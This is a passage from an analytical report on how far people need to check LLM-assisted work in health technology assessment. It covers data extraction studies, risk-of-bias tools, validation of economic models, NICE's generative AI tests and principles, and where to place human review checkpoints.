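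The most useful evidence comes from *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025). The comparison was conducted within six ongoing systematic reviews and covered 63 studies and 9,341 data elements.

Each review team first defined the data it needed. In the human-only arm, one person extracted the data and another checked them for completeness and accuracy. In the AI-assisted arm, a separate team wrote prompts, Claude extracted the data and a person checked the result. Adjudicators then compared the two extractions without knowing which was which. According to Gartlehner's slides, one adjudicator compared the entries, consulted the papers, decided which entries were wrong and rated the severity of each error. A second reviewed every discrepancy, and a third settled any disagreement between the first two. They classed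 an error as major if it significantly compromised the data and could lead to wrong conclusions.

| Measure (95% confidence interval) | Claude, checked by a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% (90.4–91.6) | 89.0% (88.3–89.6) |
| Sensitivity | 89.4% (88.6–90.1) | 86.5% (85.7–87.3) |
| Positive predictive value | 99.2% (99.0–99.4) | 98.9% (98.6–99.1) |
| Incorrect extractions | 9.0% (8.4–9.6) | 11.0% (10.4–11.7) |
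| Major errors | 2.5% (2.2–2.8) | 2.7% (2.4–3.1) |
| Median time per study, first two reviews only | 95 minutes | 142 minutes |

Over all six reviews, the AI-assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although the team found it hard to track time consistently. (Whether a company should spend that time on deeper checks is a question for later.)

An average study had about 148 data elements, so the finished AI-assisted form contained roughly 13 errors, between three and four of them major. The human-only form contained about 16 errors, four of them major.

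Most of the errors were probably missing entries. Over 99% of the values on the AI-assisted forms were correct (positive predictive value), but the process missed about a tenth of the data it should have captured (sensitivity). Missed items were the most frequent type of error in both arms. A reviewer who checked only the completed entries against the paper would therefore probably have missed most of the errors.

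The two methods agreed on 77.2% of the elements. *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, the preprint, gives the same figure. They disagreed on the other 22.8%, which is more than the two error rates combined (20%), so for at least 2.8% of the elements the extractions differed and neither was wrong. Gartlehner gives an example in which one team extracted results for all randomised patients and the other extracted results only for those who had followed the protocol. The definition allowed both, so, as with the interim and final hazard ratios, a better check could not have determined which to use without a clearer instruction.

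The difference of two percentage points in accuracy may be less certain than it looks. The confidence intervals are about as narrow as they would be if all 9,341 elements were independent, but errors tend to cluster in difficult papers and difficult reviews. In the interim results that Gartlehner presented, the error rate was 5.5% with AI assistance and 6.5% with humans alone in a review of strategies for preventing mental disorders in young people. In a review of care for bereaved people, the rates were 13.6% and 15.4%. Error rates differed far more between the reviews than between the methods, and neither review closely resembles a submission for a new medicine.

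The human-only arm also used verification, in which one person checks another's work. This was the less accurate of the two human arrangements in the experiment on 30 trials. The study supports replacing the first extractor with Claude where reviewers would otherwise use verification. It does not show that this matches having two people extract outcome data independently, as Cochrane requires.

The preprint concluded that an LLM can improve accuracy, while the published article says more cautiously that AI-assisted extraction may be a "viable, more efficient alternative". The article's claim fits the data better, especially for major errors, where the intervals overlap. The team used Claude 2.1, 3.0 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet, which newer versions have since replaced. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but people may check their output less carefully.

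These results don't include the error rate of Claude's drafts before human review, so they can't be used to work out what share of the errors the reviewers caught. The 91% accuracy is for the finished form, and it could have come from good drafts with almost no effective checking or from poor drafts that were checked carefully. Assuming the reviewers introduced no errors, they caught only a tenth of the draft errors if the drafts had an error rate of 10%, 55% if the rate was 20%, and 70% if it was 30%.

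A researcher could tell these cases apart only by keeping the LLM's draft and grading it against the same reference as the finished form. Counting the reviewer's changes would not be enough, because some of them might be wrong.

### Extracting first and comparing afterwards

Helms Andersen and colleagues suggest another division of labour, in which one person extracts the data, the AI does the same separately, and a second person examines the places where the two extractions differ. *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer*, a recent review, used an even more cautious method, in which two people extracted the data independently and finished before they looked at Claude's answers.

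Differences between two extractions of the same data can direct attention to likely errors. In the Elicit study, whenever the tool and the human reviewer extracted the same information, it was correct. Helms Andersen and colleagues' results suggest that comparing even two AI tools can reveal errors. At least one tool erred at 20 of the 90 extraction points, but the two made an identical error at only one, so someone comparing their outputs would have seen a difference at the other 19.

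The samples were small, however, and agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy on hard items. If the tools had erred independently, they would have got the same item wrong about 1.6 times (14 × 10 ÷ 90), but they did so four times, always on data from tables. A person and an LLM could both wrongly extract the tablet's interim result if it appears in the abstract, and a reviewer who checked only disagreements would not open the paper.

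### Risk of bias

Before LLMs, researchers tested human checking with RobotReviewer, a machine-learning system that reads a trial report and rates its risk of bias as "low" or "high/unclear". The ratings cover how the trial randomised patients, whether it concealed their allocation, and whether patients, staff and outcome assessors knew who received which treatment. RobotReviewer also highlights the text supporting each rating.

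Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials*, recruited 41 volunteers, most of whom had experience of systematic reviews. Each assessed four trial reports in random order, two with RobotReviewer's suggestions and two without. Reports took a mean of 755 seconds with suggestions and 824 without. After allowing for differences in speed between people, the team estimated that suggestions reduced the time by 25% (confidence interval 8% to 38%). The volunteers changed 27 of 328 suggested ratings (8%), but edited or replaced the highlighted text for 126 of the 328.

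Some volunteers worried that the highlights would make people lazy or keep them from reading the whole paper. Soboczenski and colleagues reply that people still spent over 12 minutes on each report and often edited the highlights, which is decent evidence that they did not simply click through. But the study can't show whether the 301 ratings they accepted were right, because it compared RobotReviewer's ratings only with the volunteers' final answers. If every change corrected an error, the volunteers caught 82% of RobotReviewer's errors if it was wrong on 10% of the ratings, and 41% if it was wrong on 20%.

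Jardim, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews*, tested RobotReviewer in two live reviews at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health, which also carries out HTAs. The study covered 26 trials and six reviewers. They had planned a fully manual arm, but neither project leader wanted one, so the researchers randomised 23 of the trials between two versions of the software and could not measure whether it saved time.

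The reviewers accepted 133 of 160 ratings from RobotReviewer (83%) and 130 of 160 from each other (81%). These rates are similar, but the comparison favoured the software. RobotReviewer could give only two answers, while the reviewers chose between low, high and unclear, which gave them more to correct in each other's ratings. The reviewers were also told to read RobotReviewer's ratings, so their own may have moved closer to the software's.

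Of the 27 corrections to RobotReviewer, 13 concerned whether outcome assessors knew which treatment patients had received. In 8 of the 160 ratings, RobotReviewer rated the risk of bias as low, but the reviewers finally judged it unclear or high. These are the dangerous errors for an HTA body because they make a trial look more reliable than it is.

Even a careful comparison with the paper can miss a risk of bias. Suppose the report of the tablet's trial says "double-blind", but the tablet causes a distinctive cough that lets patients guess what they are taking. The highlighted sentence supports a rating of low risk, and a reviewer would need clinical knowledge to question that rating. Selective reporting is even harder to detect from the paper alone, because the reviewer has to know which outcomes the investigators originally planned to report. Soboczenski and colleagues left selective reporting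 out of their test, partly because an article's text is arguably not enough to assess it.

Literature reviews that use LLMs still require judgement. Van der Kuil, Coimbra and colleagues (2026), in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, cite a study in which people and an LLM agreed on 61% of overall ratings with ROBINS-I, a tool for assessing non-randomised studies. In their own work, they had five LLMs apply a 21-item reporting checklist to psychological studies that group people by how their symptoms change over time, and compared the answers with those of human experts. They treated disagreement as a possible sign of a bad checklist question.

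The LLMs often accepted partial reporting. One item was whether a paper gave the number of people in each group "for all models tested". The LLMs tended to answer yes if they found the numbers for one model, while the experts answered no unless the paper gave them for every model. The team split this item in two, one about the final model and one about all the models. It also clarified other items and dropped four. On the original set of studies, agreement beyond chance (kappa) rose from 0.31–0.52 to 0.42–0.73, depending on the LLM.

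Some of that improvement is automatic, because dropping the items that cause the most disagreement raises agreement. The team also adapted the experts' old answers to the new checklist for these studies, instead of asking them to rate the papers again. Better agreement on individual items did not always bring the ranking of the studies closer to the experts' ranking. For GPT-5 mini, kappa rose from 0.52 to 0.73, but the correlation between its ranking and the experts' fell from 0.63 to 0.41.

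Still, an HTA team could use the method on a few pilot papers. If people and the LLM keep disagreeing about whether follow-up was "adequate", the team could ask instead whether the trial reported the main outcome for at least 95% of randomised patients. If a difficult question matters for the decision, the team should keep it and have people answer it.

### Written synthesis

Suppose five trials measured a tablet's effect on hospital admissions, and three found a reduction. An LLM might write that the tablet "consistently reduced admissions" and cite those three results correctly. A reviewer who checks only the cited numbers will find nothing wrong. To catch the error, they have to compare the claim with all five rows of the evidence table, including the two the LLM omitted.

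In the two-year programme, assessors reviewed nine LLM-written summaries of evidence tables. Every summary had fewer than two errors per study. The summary of the largest table, which covered 100 studies, had only 0.2 errors per study, but that still amounts to about 20 errors. Assessors rated eight of the nine summaries good or medium, so a summary can make a favourable impression and still need many corrections.

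The programme also found that extraction was less complete for papers with several subgroups, a lot of data or non-significant findings. If an LLM leaves non-significant results out of the evidence table, the tablet will look better in the table than in the trials, and a summary that matches the table exactly will repeat the bias. For the main conclusions, the reviewer therefore has to check the papers for results missing from the table.

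## What must be checked in an economic model built with AI?

An economic model can produce a wrong cost per QALY even when the numbers from the literature review are correct. The fault may lie in the model's structure, its inputs, its code or the interpretation of its results. In the heart-failure model, the structure is the three health states and the moves allowed between them. The inputs are the probabilities, costs and utilities. The code does the arithmetic, and the interpretation is what the company tells the committee about the result. A reviewer has to check each of these against something different.

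| Object of review | Possible error in the heart-failure model | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Assumes that the tablet works for life, on the evidence of a three-year trial | Clinical experts judge the assumptions; the team reruns the model with alternatives |
| Inputs | Uses a risk of 17% where the evidence supports 15% | The reviewer traces each value to its source and redoes any conversion |
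| Code | Keeps the old utility for the severe state when someone enters a new one | Extreme values, swapped arms, patient traces, reading the code, an independent rebuild |
| Interpretation | Compares the ICER with an outdated threshold | The reviewer compares each claim with the results, the scope and NICE's current rules |

*AdViSHE*, a checklist that Vemer, Corro Ramos and colleagues (2015) drew up with 47 experts, divides the task in much the same way. It has two questions on the conceptual model, two on the input data, four on the computer program, four on the outcomes and one on any other tests. Modellers complete it and say where they have reported each result, so a reviewer can see what still needs testing. Filling it in took a little over an hour for each of two trial models. Vemer and colleagues left out an overall score because a model could score well and still have a defect that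 needs correcting.

### Structure and inputs

An LLM that builds a model from a written description has to fill in whatever the description leaves out. Suppose the company specifies that the tablet cuts the yearly chance of becoming severe from 20% to 15%, but not for how long. The earlier calculation assumed a lifelong effect and gave a gain of 0.7 QALYs. A model in which the effect stops after three years could also have error-free code, but the gain would fall to 0.34 QALYs and, at the same extra cost, the ICER would rise from £30,000 to about £61,500.

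Other gaps in the specification hardly change the result. For example, the 20% could apply to all patients who start the year in the stable state, or only to those who survive the year. The second reading lowers the ICER to about £29,200. Reviewers will find it hard to tell in advance which gaps are harmless, so they need a list of the assumptions the LLM made and should rerun the model with a plausible alternative for each one the specification did not settle.

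AdViSHE's questions on model structure cover whether experts have judged the conceptual model and whether the modellers have compared it with others in the literature. The heart-failure model assumes that severe patients never recover, and a cardiologist could say whether that is true. Comparison with the literature may be less informative when an LLM proposed the structure, because the LLM may have learned from the same published models.

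The reviewer checks an input by tracing it from the model back to the page it came from and repeating every conversion. Suppose a trial reports that 40% of patients on the tablet became severe within three years. An LLM might divide by three and enter a yearly risk of 13.3%. If the risk is constant and deaths are ignored, the correct figure is 1 − 0.6^(1/3), or about 15.7%. With usual care unchanged, the error lowers the ICER from about £35,700 to £20,600. A reviewer who only checked that "40%" appears in the trial paper would approve the input.

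*Important Considerations in the Selection of AI Tools*, a 2026 study in which Claude and GPT-5.5 rebuilt published models, describes a similar mistake. One result for buprenorphine, an opioid medicine, was 81.7% of the published figure because the inputs for treatment duration were misread.

### Testing the code

A reviewer can learn a lot about the code without reading it. In a "black-box" test, the reviewer changes an input and checks whether the result changes as it should. NICE's *Validation checklist* (2025) has 14 such tests. The table shows four of them applied to the heart-failure model, plus a fifth, swapping the arms, that is not in the checklist.

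| Change | Expected result | In the heart-failure model |
|---|---|---|
| Set all utilities to 0 | No QALYs | 0 QALYs in both arms |
| Set all utilities to 1 | QALYs equal life years | 7.2 on usual care, 8 on the tablet |
| Give the tablet no effect | The same health outcomes in both arms | 4.8 QALYs in both arms |
| Set mortality to 0 | No deaths | All 10,000 patients alive after every cycle |
| Swap the two arms' inputs | The differences change sign | −0.7 QALYs and −£21,000 |

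Setting utilities to zero is a good way to find values typed into a formula. If the code contains a fixed 0.5 for the severe state, usual care will still produce 1.6 QALYs (3.2 years × 0.5). When swapping the arms, the reviewer should check the differences in costs and QALYs rather than the ICER, which stays at £30,000 when both differences change sign.

The remaining tests in NICE's checklist change the discount rate, costs, starting age, time horizon, death rate, side effects and efficacy. Their expected results don't suit every model. In the last test, for example, a more effective treatment is expected to raise the total cost of that arm. But if the tablet keeps patients out of an expensive severe state, the total could fall even if the code is correct. A failed test therefore needs an explanation before anyone changes the model.

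A model can also pass every test and still be wrong. The heart-failure model with 17% typed instead of 15% would pass all 14, because the tests show how the results respond to a change, not what the input should have been. The versions with a lifelong effect and a three-year effect would also pass.

Counting the patients in each state after each cycle gives more detail. After one cycle on usual care, 7,500 of the 10,000 patients should be stable, 2,000 severe and 500 dead. After two cycles, the counts should be 5,625, 3,000 and 1,375. If the counts do not add up to 10,000, the code is dropping or adding patients. If they do but the stable group is too large, the code may be moving severe patients back to stable, which the specification does not allow.

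"White-box" testing means reading the code line by line, or a spreadsheet cell by cell. It can locate the cause of a failed black-box test and find faults that those tests miss, such as a cost counted twice. TECH-VER, a checklist for the technical side of a model, includes both kinds of test. *The Development of a Model Validation Tool*, from CADTH (now Canada's Drug Agency), has 53 items, of which 18 concern the model's behaviour and only two concern its coding.

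According to *Technical validation of health economic models*, only 8 of 30 publications on validation checklists addressed technical aspects, while the other 22 emphasised reporting or methods. A company could therefore complete a published checklist without testing whether its model calculates correctly.

The most demanding check is an independent rebuild, in which a second modeller works from the same specification without seeing the first model. If the results differ, one of the models may contain an error, or the modellers may have filled a gap in the specification differently. A rebuild by the LLM that built the first model gives weaker assurance because it may fill the gap with the same assumption.

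Matching results are not conclusive either. In *Identical Outputs, Divergent Defensibility* (2026), an analyst used an LLM to build a model twice, once in small steps and once by delegating the whole task in a single pass. The results were almost identical, but the analyst understood the model built in steps much better and could defend it more easily. The study recommends checking the implementation itself, for instance whether probabilities sum to one and whether the code matches its documentation. Only one analyst took part, and LLMs did the grading, so this is more an illustration than a finding. Still, an EAG will ask the company why its model works as it does, and the company will need to justify the modelling choices rather than attribute them to the LLM.

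### Three coding errors and a 37% deviation

NICE's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in health economic modelling* (2025) reports three tests that its HTA Innovation Laboratory ran with two companies that specialise in generative AI. At the time, NICE had not knowingly received a company model developed with such tools.

One of the companies, Estima Scientific, rebuilt a Markov model from NICE's guideline on medicines associated with dependence or withdrawal symptoms. Its staff used the published report to prepare an outline in Word and a spreadsheet of inputs. An LLM then wrote the model in R, building, running and checking a small part at a time. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did this in 24 minutes, but GPT-4o could not complete the task.

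A person checked the 1,500 lines of code and found three errors. Yet NICE reports that total costs and QALYs deviated from the original model by 23% with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and by 37% with Sonnet 3.7, although the conclusion about cost-effectiveness stayed the same. Sonnet 3.7 had produced the smallest deviations on three simpler models, so a company should be wary of choosing an LLM based on easy examples.

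Estima attributed most of the deviation to differences in assumptions and modelling approach. If that is right, correcting all three coding errors would have left most of the deviation. A reviewer who reads the code line by line can confirm that it correctly applies a treatment effect for life, but also needs to know whether the effect should last that long. The LLM had also written a technical report, which NICE said stated the assumptions clearly. Someone comparing that report with the original guideline could have found the likely source of the deviation without reading any R code.

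NICE strongly recommends line-by-line quality control for models built with AI, as for those built by people. It also suggests involving economists wherever the model depends on a pivotal assumption, and verifying or at least documenting every assumption. These suggestions address what went wrong here more directly than line-by-line quality control does.

The explanation comes from the developer, and NICE leaves the detailed analysis to a future publication. The three errors are only the ones the reviewer found. Newer LLMs probably write cleaner code than the ones tested, but writing better code does not let them recover an assumption that nobody wrote down.

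In another test, Value Analytics Labs used its own tool to rebuild an American model of lecanemab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease, and adapt it to the UK. The rebuilt model gave an ICER of $360,000 per QALY, compared with $236,000 in the original. NICE thinks the results probably differed because the models started from different costs for each age group. The company still judged its model fit for purpose, because the main aim was adaptation, and moved on to the next stage.

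Experts helped choose five inputs to replace: the discount rate, background mortality, costs, utilities and disease progression. The tool found UK sources and updated the code. The new ICER was between £190,000 and £250,000 per QALY, depending on whether utilities varied with age. This was higher than the figures in NICE's appraisal of the drug, and NICE did not have enough information to tell why.

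The company had some reason to continue. Costs were among the inputs it replaced, so removing the American figures may also have removed the original discrepancy. But the company owned the tool and also decided whether the result was good enough, and NICE reports no limit set beforehand on how far the rebuilt model could deviate. Once the inputs had changed, nobody could easily separate the effects of the UK data from faults in the rebuilt model. A reviewer could have assessed the model more easily if the team had explained the 53% difference in the ICER before changing the inputs.

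### When does an error change the decision?

A percentage deviation in total costs or QALYs says little about the decision, because the ICER depends on the difference between two treatments. Suppose an existing treatment costs £50,000 and gives 6.0 QALYs, and a new one costs £62,000 and gives 6.5. The ICER is

£12,000 ÷ 0.5 = £24,000 per QALY.

Now suppose the model understates QALYs by 5%, either in both arms or only in the new treatment's arm.

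| Error in QALYs | Existing treatment | New treatment | Gain | ICER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 | £24,000 |
| 5% too low in both arms | 5.7 | 6.175 | 0.475 | about £25,300 |
| 5% too low for the new treatment only | 6.0 | 6.175 | 0.175 | about £68,600 |

The correct ICER is just below NICE's threshold range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. An error in both arms raises it to slightly above the lower limit, but the same percentage error in only one arm raises it to almost twice the upper limit.

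If the model understates QALYs by a share x in both arms, the ICER becomes £24,000 ÷ (1 − x). If it understates only the new treatment's QALYs, the ICER becomes £12,000 ÷ (0.5 − 6.5x). An error of about 31% in both arms would push the ICER above £35,000, as would an error of only 2.4% in the new treatment's arm alone. The new treatment's total of 6.5 QALYs is 13 times the 0.5 QALY gain, so a 1% error in that total changes the gain by 13%.

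Errors that make a treatment look more cost-effective than it is are more worrying for an HTA body than errors in the other direction. A treatment with a true ICER of £68,600 would appear to cost £24,000 per QALY if the model overstated its QALYs by a little over 5%. A company's reviewer also has less reason to question a favourable result.

Estima's deviations of 23% and 37% are therefore hard to interpret. They are absolute percentages, so they don't show whether the rebuilt model's results were too high or too low. In the example above, understating QALYs by 23% in both arms would give an ICER of about £31,200, and understating them by 37% would give about £38,100. If costs were also too low by the same percentage, the ICER would not change. But if only the new treatment's QALYs were 23% too low, the new treatment would appear to give fewer QALYs than the old one.

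A more useful test would report errors in the extra costs and extra QALYs. *Important Considerations in the Selection of AI Tools* reports the QALY errors for an oncology model. Across three model structures, Claude's QALY gains ranged from 97.7% to 105.8% of the published gain, and GPT-5.5's from 82.5% to 103.7%. If the QALY gain were 82.5% of the correct figure, the ICER in the example would rise from £24,000 to about £29,100. Claude was closer to the published gain under all three structures, but only slightly under one, so a company should test an LLM on the structure it plans to use.

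The company also has to interpret the ICER correctly. NICE's new range applies to technology appraisals, but NICE has not extended it to all its guidance, and treatments for ultra-rare diseases have a much higher range of £100,000 to £300,000. An LLM trained mostly on older documents could easily apply the previous, lower range to standard appraisals. If the LLM also drafts the report, the reviewer should compare each statement with the economic model's output. For example, "The tablet is cost-effective" might be true in the main analysis but false if the effect is assumed to wear off after three years.

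### How many errors do people make?

Models built by people are often wrong too. *Assessment of technical errors and validation processes in economic models* (Radeva, Hopkin and colleagues, 2020) used NICE's published documents to count the technical errors in companies' models across all 41 single-medicine appraisals that NICE completed in 2017.

| Reported errors | Appraisals |
|---|---|
| None | 2 (5%) |
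| 1 to 4 | 19 (46%) |
| 5 to 9 | 16 (39%) |
| More than 10 | 4 (10%) |

Transcription and logic errors each made up 29% of the total, and computational errors 25%. Every model had gone through at least one type of validation before submission. The true numbers may be higher, since unnoticed errors would not have appeared in the documents.

In eight appraisals, the errors were notable enough to appear in NICE's final appraisal document, and all eight medicines received a positive recommendation. The recommendations do not show that the errors were harmless, because the company or the EAG may have corrected them before the committee decided, and NICE recommends most of the medicines it evaluates.

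The three errors in Estima's code would fall within the most common group in the table, but this doesn't show that an LLM is as good as a human modeller. Estima's reviewer counted errors in code that reproduced an existing model, whereas Radeva and colleagues counted reported errors in new models, for which the companies also had to choose the structure and find the inputs. In a fair comparison, people and LLMs would work separately from the same specification, and reviewers would grade all the models without knowing who had built them.

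### Can AI check a model?

Value Analytics Labs also tested whether an LLM could apply NICE's checklist to a Markov model in Excel. NICE had developed the model for its asthma guideline and had already checked it. A program changed the inputs, and OpenAI's o4-mini compared the new results with the originals and decided whether the model had passed.

The LLM agreed with the human check on 12 of the 14 items. One of the other two did not apply because the treatment had no side effects in the model. The other was the test that sets utilities to zero, which the LLM marked as failed. NICE found that a person had forgotten to reset the utilities that varied by age and sex, and the model passed after someone corrected the set-up. *Can Generative AI Automate Health Economic Model Verification?*, an abstract by Chhatwal, Samur and colleagues from the company and NICE, leaves out the item that did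 not apply and reports 12 passes in 13 tests.

The LLM was right to object, since the asthma model still produced QALYs when it should have produced none. But the model had already passed NICE's quality checks, so the test contained few errors for the LLM to find. Software that answered "pass" every time would have agreed with the human check on the same 12 items. The experiment gives some reassurance about false alarms but provides very little evidence about the detection rate.

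It is also unclear how much the LLM added. Ordinary code can check whether total QALYs equal zero and will give the same answer each time. An LLM could be more useful for finding the right cells in an unfamiliar spreadsheet or explaining why a test failed. NICE notes that the exercise left out harder tests modellers commonly use, such as swapping the arms or changing survival curves, which may require changes to the model's structure.

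In the 2026 case study *AI-Driven ISPOR-SMDM Validation of an Excel-Based Cost-Effectiveness Model*, an AI system took 65 minutes to validate a model with 1,360 formulas. It found no formula that failed to run, and the model passed all 25 of its built-in checks. But a formula that multiplies the wrong two cells also runs, so a clean result is hard to interpret unless the researchers know which errors the model contains.

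Planting known errors in a model is one way to test an AI checker. *Can a large language model quality control a health economic model* describes a test in which researchers at the consultancy Genesis Research put 72 errors into a real cancer model, including wrong units, broken references and faulty logic. They measured which errors an LLM would find and whether it would find them again on another run. *Automated technical verification of health economic models using a generative AI agent* describes a larger test, with 120 planted errors in 25 models. Its system combines an LLM with conventional software that maps the formulas and runs tests from TECH-VER and AdViSHE. This division of labour seems sensible, because conventional software can check that the number of patients stays constant without interpreting anything.

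Drug companies are also developing their own checkers. *Automated quality control of health economic Excel models*, by staff at AstraZeneca, describes a Claude-based system that combines TECH-VER with the Canadian 53-item tool. According to the abstract, no published method existed for automating such checks in Excel, although Chhatwal and colleagues had presented theirs in 2025. An in-house checker could help a company remove errors before submission, but the EAG would still need its own tests because the company would have built both the model and the checker.

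*Off-the-shelf LLM, human expert, or purpose-built agent* (2026), the most informative comparison so far, tested three kinds of reviewer with a fixed amount of time. The purpose-built AI agent did better than both human experts and an off-the-shelf LLM, especially on logic errors, and took about two hours per economic model. Of the errors the agent reported, 85% were genuine, compared with 31% for the LLM. To confirm 20 genuine errors, a person would have to investigate about 24 of the agent's reports or about 65 of the LLM's.

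The study attributes the human result to time pressure rather than lack of skill. That is plausible, and deadlines do constrain HTA, but the study used only one time limit, so it cannot show how well the experts would have done with another day. The best results came from using the agent first and having a senior person judge its reports. This arrangement could still miss errors the agent did not report, and the mammography experiments suggest that people may look less critically at whatever the software leaves unmarked. A reviewer could reduce that risk by testing the assumptions and main calculations before opening the agent's report.

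Planted errors are also limited as a test, because the easiest ones to plant and score are clear mistakes such as a broken formula. An assumption that the tablet works for life is harder to classify as an error, because some experts may consider it reasonable. An AI checker could therefore find nearly every planted error and still offer little protection against the kind of deviation that Estima reported.

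### What does NICE recommend?

NICE's laboratory drew on its literature review, the tests and three workshops to write 19 principles for using generative AI in economic models. NICE says that it did not use a formal method to reach consensus. The review found only 25 studies, and more than 90% of them were conference abstracts from 2024 by commercial authors. Vendors continue to test their own products. For example, *Rapid and High-Fidelity Replication of Economic Models*, by Amdahl and Grindley of Avalere Health, evaluates the company's tool SensePredict.

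The principles add some detail to NICE's general position that AI should support people and not replace them. NICE wants human oversight at critical stages, with more oversight where the risk is higher, by people whose expertise fits the stage. For example, a clinician may be best placed to question the health states and a data scientist to examine the software. Companies should use a diagram to show which tasks people performed and which AI performed.

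To assess accuracy, NICE advises companies to choose their performance measures in advance, including the error rate and the time people spend on checking and correction, and to compare the results with typical human error rates as well as an ideal standard. Because an LLM may give different answers to the same instructions, NICE also suggests measures such as fixing the software's random settings or comparing several LLMs. Fixed settings make a result easier to reproduce, but the same wrong assumption can still recur in every run.

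Some of the advice goes further than the evidence supports. NICE says early case studies show that generative AI can accurately adapt models to other countries "with minimal human intervention", and it cites the Alzheimer's test as further support. But the report on that test says the work relied on expert oversight and the accuracy of the adapted model was hard to judge. NICE is more cautious about using AI to build complex models, a use whose value it considers uncertain.

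The principles also leave the choice of tests largely to the company. "Rigorous validation" could mean running 14 black-box tests, or it could include questioning every assumption and rebuilding the model. A company that reported only the black-box tests could claim to have followed the principle without examining what drove most of the deviation in Estima's model.

The most practical suggestion is that companies consider submitting a standard model alongside the AI-assisted one while these methods are new. This would use up much of the time that AI saves, and NICE acknowledges that HTA bodies would need extra resources to assess both. But the standard model would give the EAG an independent comparison if different people built it and did not copy the LLM's assumptions. If one heart-failure model gave £30,000 per QALY and the other £61,500, the EAG would know to check for different assumptions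 about how long the tablet works, even if both models had passed every code test.

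## How much should people check, and at which points?

A company has limited expert time, so it has to choose which AI outputs people check and when. It cannot make this choice for each step separately, because each step of an assessment uses the results of earlier ones.

### How errors pass from one step to the next

Suppose an assessment has five steps (search, screening, data extraction, synthesis and the economic model), each with a 95% chance of being right. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Lin and Yeh (2026), in *meta-pipe*, do the same calculation for their ten-stage LLM system for literature reviews and get 60%.

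They add that this substantially overstates the problem. People correct some errors along the way, conventional software does the statistics, and many errors do not cause others. It is also doubtful that errors at different steps are independent, since an LLM that misreads the protocol may misread it at every step. Without assuming independence, the chance that all five steps are right could be anywhere from 75% (if no two errors occur in the same assessment) to 95% (if they always occur together).

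Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRigor*, tested an LLM system that handles every stage from finding studies to drafting the manuscript. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of its results that are correct with the share of the correct results it finds. When given correct inputs from the earlier stages, the system scored 86.3% for delivering complete results. In seven cases where each stage used the previous stage's output, it scored 77.0%, and the best rival system scored about 67%. The two tests differ, so the nine-point drop only roughly indicates how much performance the system lost between stages.

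The team also traced errors through the saved outputs of three systems. When a system attached a number to the wrong outcome, population or time point, the mistake could change both the statistical inputs and which result the system assessed for risk of bias, and it then reached the final report. For the heart-failure tablet, a system that picked the interim hazard ratio might then assess the risk of bias in the interim analysis, and every later page would be consistent with the wrong number.

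Agarwal and Chaudhuri (2026), in *From task validation to workflow assurance in health technology assessment*, argue that testing AI task by task is not enough. If screening misses an important study, the company can mislead the committee even if its synthesis and model are perfect. They want evaluators to test the whole workflow as well, and to examine whether the overall assessment remains robust. Their letter contains no data, but *PARIS* (2026), which describes another LLM review system, also notes that developers design and evaluate most systems stage by stage. Good results at one stage may not carry over to the next. *SciLitBench* (2026), a benchmark that covers both screening and extraction, distinguishes finding most of the relevant studies from extracting their evidence completely.

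Checking after every step leaves fewer errors than a single review at the end only if reviewers can catch errors early that they would miss later. In the five-step example, reviewers who corrected 60% of the faulty steps would raise the accuracy of each step from 95% to 98%, and that of the whole chain from 77% to about 90%. A single review at the end that corrected 60% of the faulty assessments would do equally well (about 91%). Reviewers often can catch more early, because someone checking the extraction form has the trial paper open, whereas someone reading the final report sees a hazard ratio that matches the evidence table. Early corrections also take less work, since nobody has to rerun the economic model.

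### What the checkpoint study can show

*Where Must the Human Remain in the Loop?* (Dhaundiyal, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), an abstract for ISPOR Europe, compared human checks at different points in an AI workflow. All six authors work for Evalueserve, which sells such workflows.

One study used 100 intermediate outputs from an AI-assisted HTA workflow, covering ten combinations of cancer product and indication. The outputs included the framing of the question, extracted data, choices of comparator and endpoint, and citations. Experts judged 40 of the outputs wrong, with 14 material errors, 21 moderate and 5 minor. The team then compared four strategies: no review, one review of the final output, one review at the midpoint (after data extraction and the choice of comparators and endpoints), and a review at each critical step.

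The results rest on the team's advance decisions about which checkpoint could reasonably catch each type of error. Nobody measured how many errors reviewers found at these points. The last two columns of the table show the results if reviewers found only 60% of the errors they could reasonably catch, with one chance to find each.

| Strategy | Errors left, of 40 | Material errors left, of 14 | Errors left at 60% detection | Material errors left at 60% detection |
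|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 40 | 14 | 40 | 14 |
| Final review | 24 | 1 | about 30 | about 6 |
| Midpoint review | 14 | 0 | about 24 | about 6 |
| Review at each critical step | 0 | 0 | 16 | about 6 |

The zero for review at each critical step reflects the team's assumption that some checkpoint could catch every error in the sample, and does not show that real reviewers would catch them all.

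The study is more useful for showing which errors reviewers can see at each stage. Under the team's assumptions, a final reviewer, however careful, could not reasonably have found 24 of the 40 errors, which supports reviewing some work before the end. The case for reviewing every step is weaker, because the midpoint review already removed all the material errors and the additional checkpoints removed only moderate and minor ones.

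More checkpoints can also mean less attention at each. If one midpoint review found 90% of the errors it could catch, about 17 errors would remain. If the company spread the same hours over every critical step and detection fell to 55%, 18 would remain. Dhaundiyal and colleagues call for prospective studies that include real-world timing and the trade-off between expert effort and errors avoided.

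Lin and Yeh's system has five mandatory points at which a person decides. They describe these as ways to build trust, not as proven improvements in quality. They say human oversight could improve or degrade the system's accuracy, and they have not yet tested its effect.

### Four ways to divide the work

| Design | Errors most likely to remain | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts and a person verifies | Omissions, and plausible entries that the person accepts | About an hour per article in one study of extraction |
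| A person and AI work independently, and someone resolves the differences | Errors that both make | The full task for one person, plus the comparison |
| A person decides, and AI acts as second reviewer | Errors that the AI also makes or fails to flag | The full task for one person, plus arbitration |
| People see only uncertain or high-impact items | Confident errors, and errors in items wrongly classed as unimportant | The least, if the selection works |

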